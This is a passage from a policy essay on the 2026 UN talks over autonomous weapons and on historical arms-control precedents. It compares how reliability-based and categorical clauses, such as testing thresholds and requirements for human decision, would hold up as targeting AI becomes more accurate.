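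Governments also disagreed about whether the clause added anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, moved it from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Türkiye still said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, worried that the focus on legal compliance was making human control seem less important in its own right.

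Delegates also narrowed the reliability clauses. The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft's requirements for predictable and reliable targeting functions and for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". But another United Nations transcript describes how delegates had gradually changed the wording to limit testing to simulations, and in a third, one delegation asked for the word "realistic" to be restored. Even live-fire trials did not reveal how badly the M85 bomblet would perform in Lebanon, and testing only in simulations would be more likely to miss such problems.

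The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement". A week later delegates gave their views on it at a preparatory meeting, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama missed ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. France listed four subjects that still needed work:

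- legal reviews of modified weapons
- limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission
- the technical details of testing
- how to put accountability into practice

The last round of talks thus weakened both reliability-based and categorical clauses. Delegates who wanted fewer obligations had no reason to keep the testing requirements just because they were technical.

The July draft also omitted earlier versions' restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but urged states to add both clauses to the report when they adopted it.

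### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to accept a categorical rule for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 US nuclear strategy had committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. The US defence act for 2025 includes a principle of human action in carrying out a nuclear decision and, like the other two commitments, sets no performance threshold.

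The two presidents did not say why a human must decide. They may have thought that nobody should leave such a choice to a machine, feared that software would start a war by accident, or wanted to keep the power themselves. Their statement does not depend on any of these reasons, so a better model would not change what it requires.

Even a purely technical objection would last unusually long here, because testers could run only simulations. Simulation results can depend heavily on the scenario, as they did in the wargames where models behaved differently under a deadline.

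But the Lima statement is not a treaty, has no inspectors, and does not bind either president's successor. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response. Neither side is known to have given up a system or a plan because of it. In that respect it resembles the balloon ban of 1899, which governments accepted when they had to give up little.

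The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | Form | Ground | Effect of better machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | Conditional | Reliability | More weapons pass |
| "Appropriate" human judgment under the directive | Conditional | Not stated | The words stay, but officials may accept less judgment |
| UN draft's ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law | Total | Mostly reliability | It covers fewer weapons |
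| UN draft's call for human control | Conditional | Compliance with the law | The clause stays, but its stated reason weakens |
| ICRC's ban on targeting people | Total | Errors, misuse and principle | The ban stays, but the argument from errors weakens |
| US–China nuclear statement | Total | Not stated | None |

### What governments want, and why

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take, which would let a state meet the requirement with whatever it already does.

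The United States was more positive about the experts' work and praised their explanation of why control and human judgment help armies obey the law. It wanted more talks on how existing rules apply, probably for several more years, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its 2018 paper had already asked states not to stigmatise the technology. India used the same word in September when it warned against stigmatising emerging technologies. It wanted more time to deliberate and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

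China's statement in September was brief. It supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. In a working paper of 2022 it had proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and gave them five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They work without any human control for the whole of a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they start.
- They kill indiscriminately.
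- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban on systems with all of these features would restrict China very little. The ban is based mostly on the risk of losing control of the machine, which better engineering could prevent. China could support the ban and still build autonomous weapons that people can stop.

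Ukraine has a more immediate interest in the outcome. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first time such drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. A ban on autonomously targeting people would forbid such attacks. Because Russia jams Ukraine's radio links and outnumbers its troops, giving up these attacks could lead to more Ukrainian deaths.

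Ukraine was not in the group leading the push for a quick treaty at the November conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, mentions Ukraine among the European and NATO states.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led that push. According to Jurist, supporters of a treaty argued that governments had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states also see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. Austria said humans must always remain in control, and feared that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself.

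The supporters wanted different things. Switzerland preferred a binding treaty but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said the new mandate "could be" for negotiations, but was ready to work toward a mandate that everyone accepted.

### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened on 16 November 2026, and Le Poidevin reported that day that the US and Russia looked set to resist binding rules (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

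Most of the states present wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, and the Guardian reported that more than 100 were pushing for new law. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) followed the wording of the mandate through the week, relying partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

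| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
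| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2:00 version no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, since the convention's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Delegates said quietly that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

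The conference ended on 21 November. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays a ban on weapons that target people.

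Switzerland has a point, because the previous mandate called only for elements and the new one calls for an instrument. But the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028, and they can influence every clause in the meantime. By then, armies will also have had two more years to become dependent on the weapons.

### Was the dispute about reasons or legal force?

Most of the changes Løvold reports concerned legal force. "Negotiate" became "elaborate", "protocol" became "instrument", and "binding" first became partly binding and then was removed. Fewer concerned whether the instrument should contain new rules or only "clarify" and "codify" old ones. None concerned the reason for limiting autonomous weapons, and Løvold doesn't mention any argument that night about whether the machines are unreliable or whether killing by machine is wrong.

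The reason for limiting autonomous weapons still matters to the dispute over new rules. If the only problem is that some of these weapons can't comply with the laws of war, those laws already forbid the ones that can't, and the United States' proposal to explain existing law better is reasonable. Existing law is much less help to a state that thinks machines should not select people as targets even when they do so accurately, because the law generally allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers and doesn't explicitly specify who or what must choose the targets. Such a state needs a new rule, unless it thinks the Martens clause already supplies one.

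A draft that justifies human control by legal compliance therefore lets opponents of a treaty agree with every clause and still ask why a binding agreement needs to restate existing law. The conference president's description of the next two years has the same problem. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the work would clarify which weapons should be banned under international humanitarian law and which ones states could merely regulate. That leaves little room for a ban on a weapon that would otherwise be lawful.

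But a government's reasons for limiting these weapons do not determine its position on a treaty. A government worried only about errors may still want a treaty so that every army has to meet the same testing standard, which would prevent the many national interpretations that Austria fears. A government may also endorse the principle of human control while refusing any duty that others could hold it to, as Russia does. Russia would probably have objected to the word "negotiate" even if the treaty's supporters had based their whole case on human dignity.

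Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. One alternative is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The resolution led to consultations in New York. General Assembly resolutions do not create binding law, but the Assembly can call a conference to write a treaty, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016.

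Russia said in September that using other forums would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiated text, also warned against leaving the CCW because that could deepen divisions. A majority in New York could restore "prohibitions and restrictions" and even add the ban on targeting people, but the result would bind only the states that joined.

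## How can a limit be written to last as AI improves?

The CCW's experts have two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and they do not know what the weapons will be able to do by then. Drafters cannot control how much armies will want the weapons, and that demand probably matters more than any wording. But the wording helps determine whether a limit lapses when the weapons improve, and how easily a government can follow it on paper while ignoring it in practice.

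### Why some arms limits hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the cluster munitions treaty. They count a limit as successful if it restrains what states do, whether or not it is legally binding. In their account, states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. States can sustain the limit if the line is clear, armies can stay within it in wartime, rivals can check each other's compliance, and not too many countries have to join.

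Whether a limit lasts depends most on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, also ranks effectiveness first, especially the ability to reach enemies who were previously out of reach. He adds that states resist banning weapons they have already deployed, and more readily accept bans on weapons whose wounds field hospitals can't treat, such as those with fragments that don't show up on X-rays.

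Autonomous weapons do badly on all three counts. They can reach targets despite jamming, armies have begun to field them, and they cause ordinary wounds. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states were unlikely to agree to specific rules soon, largely because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has reduced that uncertainty in a way that makes a ban harder. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power.

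A limit on AI is also hard to make clear. Soldiers can understand "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. They also find that bans on whole weapons have done better than rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets and not others. Complicated arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did work, but they had only two main parties and limited what each side owned in peacetime. Since Scharre and Lamberth wrote, five states have left the landmine treaty and Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty, so the record of total bans now looks weaker.

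An army that honours a limit wants to know whether its enemy does too. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than foreign disapproval does. That fear depends on someone noticing a breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but Sauer points out that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating about it.

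A promise may also lose credibility over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that the gain from breaking a promise may outgrow the penalty. If the penalty is eight times what a state would gain today, and the gain doubles every year, the penalty stops deterring after three years. Another difficulty is that future leaders may have different aims. Both difficulties apply to a promise not to use autonomous weapons.

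As an alternative, Patell and Guest propose making the forbidden act difficult or impossible, rather than only attaching consequences to it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar when they destroyed their stocks and factories. This would achieve less with AI, because an army can delete its targeting software in front of inspectors and keep a copy.

### The ban on blinding lasers

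Campaigners often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before any army had used the weapon in battle. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed banning the use of lasers against people in 1986. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an ICRC lawyer's account of the negotiations, reports that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Others argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, much as Haldane had defended gas. In January 1995 the American delegate still opposed a ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes his view that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

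That spring a Chinese company advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. An American rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away was about to go into production. These products persuaded indifferent governments that the danger was real. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. The Pentagon dropped its opposition on 1 September, and the CCW's members adopted the ban six weeks later.

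The timing was fortunate because the weapon was close enough to being ready to worry governments, but no army depended on it yet. Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best opportunity to control a weapon is probably when a battle-ready version seems imminent. The ICRC (2019) reported that Brazil's delegate to the talks on autonomous weapons spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity". That window is closing for weapons that attack people and has already closed for those that attack radars and missiles.

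The ban is also narrow. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their functions. It protects naked eyes and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or dazzle people temporarily, and the ban does not cover blinding that results incidentally from legitimate use of lasers. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments refused. The final text closely follows the wording of the Pentagon's September announcement.

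The protocol has no inspectors, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties in July 2024.

Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) treats the laser ban as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons before their widespread use. Sauer thinks the comparison is weak because blinding lasers were exotic, niche weapons, whereas autonomy could improve almost any weapon. The precedent shows that states can ban a weapon by its purpose before they have seen its victims, but it is poor evidence that they would give up something they value. Even a ban limited to weapons that target people would deprive armies of more than the laser ban did. An army that gives up blinding lasers can use dazzlers, but a drone that has lost its radio link may have no other way to finish its attack.

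### Eight limits compared

| Limit | Main ground | Form | Military value | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Inaccuracy | Total, for five years | Low, then rising | None | Expired, and the main air powers rejected renewal |
| Gas, 1925 | Principle | In effect, no first use | Limited against prepared troops | None | States broke it against weak enemies, then strengthened it |
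| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Principle | Total, by intended use | Limited against prepared troops | Inspectors | No withdrawals, some serious breaches |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Principle | Total, but narrow | Low, with substitutes | None | Full compliance |
| Long-lived mines, 1996 | Unreliability | Failure rates or fencing | High | Reports only | In force, but permits much mine-laying |
| All anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mixed | Total | Disputed | Mostly reports | Five withdrawals |
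| US policy on cluster duds, 2008 | Unreliability | 1% limit from a set date | High | The Pentagon's own tests | Reversed before the deadline |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Mixed | Total, with exemptions by design | High for some states | Mostly reports | One withdrawal, no confirmed use by members |

Two of the eight limits ended completely, the balloon ban of 1899 and the American policy on duds. Both rested mainly on unreliability, but this could be chance. If the reason for a limit made no difference and the two failures were spread at random, both would fall among the three limits based mainly on unreliability 3 times in 28, or about 11% of the time. If we also count the cluster munitions treaty in that group, because duds were one reason for it, the chance rises to 21%.

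Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the cases are not independent. The 1925 gas ban led to the 1993 ban, and the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. The weapons' military value also varies with the grounds for limiting them. The laser ban might have held because of its principle, because armies had little use for the weapon, or both, and the table does not show which. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's features. The cases are more useful for identifying mistakes to avoid than for proving that any particular wording works.

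### Thresholds, deadlines and proof

A performance threshold looks precise, and states that want a weapon can accept a rule of this kind about it. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses the 1996 mine protocol to argue that regulation would probably do more than a ban to make autonomous weapons comply with the law. But the major military powers joined the protocol partly because it permitted most of what they wanted to do.

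A threshold for AI also needs a tester who did not build the weapon, as the M85's misleading test results suggest. No army will readily give a rival its targeting software, so the tester would probably be a separate office of the same government, and a minister can shrink that office.

An expiry date forces governments to reconsider a limit, but in a body that works by consensus, it also lets one state end the limit by refusing to renew it. If the limit stands until members agree to change it, one state can prevent them from loosening it. A review date without an expiry date therefore protects the limit better. The length of the term also matters, because the case for renewal weakens with every year that errors fall.

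Another option is to forbid a weapon until someone proves it is safe. Human Rights Watch also argues for caution, writing that scientific uncertainty should not delay action, but it wants a permanent ban. The drafters would have to name who accepts the proof. If each government certifies its own weapons, the rule is not much stricter than the Pentagon's directive. If all members must agree, any rival can withhold approval, and the temporary ban may never end. A standing panel of experts could publish its findings and leave the decision to a large majority of members, but armies would still have to show the panel their test data.

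### Purpose and human control

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules last better when they concern what a weapon is meant to do, because nobody can predict the technical details. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion defines chemical weapons by their intended use. An equivalent for AI might prohibit any system intended to select and attack people without a human decision. The rule would apply whatever software the system used, so a company could not escape it by replacing a neural network with a new technique.

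Inspectors can ask whether a stock of chemicals is too large for its stated purpose, but they can't judge software by quantity, because the same program can run on one drone or on 100,000. What a model can do may not reveal its purpose either, since one that finds people in rubble after an earthquake might also find soldiers in a trench. Inspectors would have to look at other evidence, such as warheads, training exercises and records of past attacks, and a government could hide much of that.

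Sauer prefers a positive duty to keep force under human control. He thinks diplomats lost years trying to define autonomous weapons as a category, when they should have asked which tasks a person must perform. The control he would require varies with the situation. A frigate's defences may fire by themselves at incoming missiles for short periods on an open sea. But for a tank's AI-assisted gun in a city, he thinks a person who understands the situation must trigger every shell. This duty doesn't lapse when accuracy improves, and it allows missile defence. But its flexibility also suits governments such as Russia's, which wants each state to define control for itself.

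Drafters can also give several reasons for one rule. Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons because they cross a moral line, may break the law, leave nobody accountable, can be hacked, and could cause arms races or spread to abusive groups. If each of five reasons independently had an even chance of still persuading people in 20 years, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one still did. But the reasons are connected, since a machine that was both more accurate and more secure would weaken several at once. Opponents may also refute the weakest reason and claim that the whole case for the rule has failed. Drafters could answer this in advance by stating in a preamble that each reason is sufficient on its own.

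### Three clauses and one improving weapon

A hypothetical weapon with a 5% error rate that halves every year would reach 0.5% after about 3.3 years and 0.05% after about 6.6 years. The table shows how three possible clauses would apply at each error rate.

| | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 10,000 attacks | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| It must make fewer errors than soldiers, who err 1% of the time | Forbids use | Allows use | Allows use |
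| Its error rate must be below 0.1% in an independent test | Forbids use | Forbids use | Allows use if it passes |
| A human must decide on each attack | Still binds | Still binds | Still binds |

The comparison with soldiers is the first limit to stop restraining the weapon, but it could start again. If better training cut the soldiers' error rate to 0.4%, the weapon at 0.5% would no longer qualify. The comparison also requires soldiers who still do the job. After an army has left a task to machines for ten years, its soldiers may be out of practice, and a mediocre machine could beat them easily. Drafters could avoid this by fixing the baseline at 1%, but the clause would then be an ordinary threshold.

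The testing clause lasts longer. It may exclude even the best version for a while, because a weapon with half the permitted error rate will often fail a strict test by chance.

The third clause still binds at every stage, but it may prevent fewer mistakes as AI improves. Suppose an operator who often sees bad proposals stays alert and stops 60% of them, while one who hardly ever sees any stops only 10%. In 20,000 proposed attacks, the first operator would prevent 600 mistakes at a 5% error rate, and the second would prevent one at a 0.05% error rate. These rates are invented, but if operators become less attentive as errors become rarer, a human check will prevent far fewer mistakes. Anyone who supported the clause only as a way to catch errors would then have little reason to defend it, while someone who thinks a person must take responsibility for killing would have as much reason as before,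 as long as the operator really decides.

The two clauses protect more together. If a weapon with a 5% error rate needs only human approval and the operator approves everything, all 500 mistakes go through. The testing clause would have kept that weapon out of service. Once the weapon passes the test, the human clause still applies. The drafters would need to join the clauses with "and", because "or" would let an army meet only the easier one.

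### What a lasting rule can cost

A rule that does not depend on accuracy will also restrain accurate machines. In the example, soldiers acting alone would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 attacks, and the best version of the weapon would make five. Requiring human control does not necessarily cause the 95 extra mistakes, because a person can approve the attacks the machine proposes. The extra mistakes occur when there is no time or radio link for approval and the army sends soldiers instead.

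Old rules can also survive out of habit. In 1899 states banned bullets that expand inside the body, and many armies still avoid them. Police forces use them routinely, partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Scharre and Lamberth use this example to show that the line between permitted and forbidden weapons often follows earlier bans rather than logic. The ban's survival does not prove that it is worth having, though it may be, since it limits wounds in war.

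A treaty could reduce this risk by putting the lasting duty in the main text and the details that will age in an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its lists of chemicals in an annex. An annex on autonomous weapons could contain test conditions, reporting rules and standards for operators. Members could let a simple majority tighten the annex but require a larger majority to loosen it, although states that rely on the weapons might then refuse to join.

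Nominal approval is harder to prevent. An officer who spends five seconds on each attack could approve 10,000 in about 14 hours, while one who spends a minute on each would need about 167 hours. Both would comply with a clause that requires only "a human decision." Drafters could cap how many attacks one person may approve in an hour, and require that the person be able to see the evidence and refuse without penalty.

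Armies could test whether operators are paying attention by mixing false targets into exercises and measuring how many they catch. Counting refusals would not show this, because a very accurate machine gives operators few reasons to refuse. The exercises would probably overstate their usual attention, since operators might be more careful when they suspect a test. Such a test would reintroduce an error rate into a categorical rule, but it would measure the operator's errors, so a more accurate machine would not be enough to pass it.
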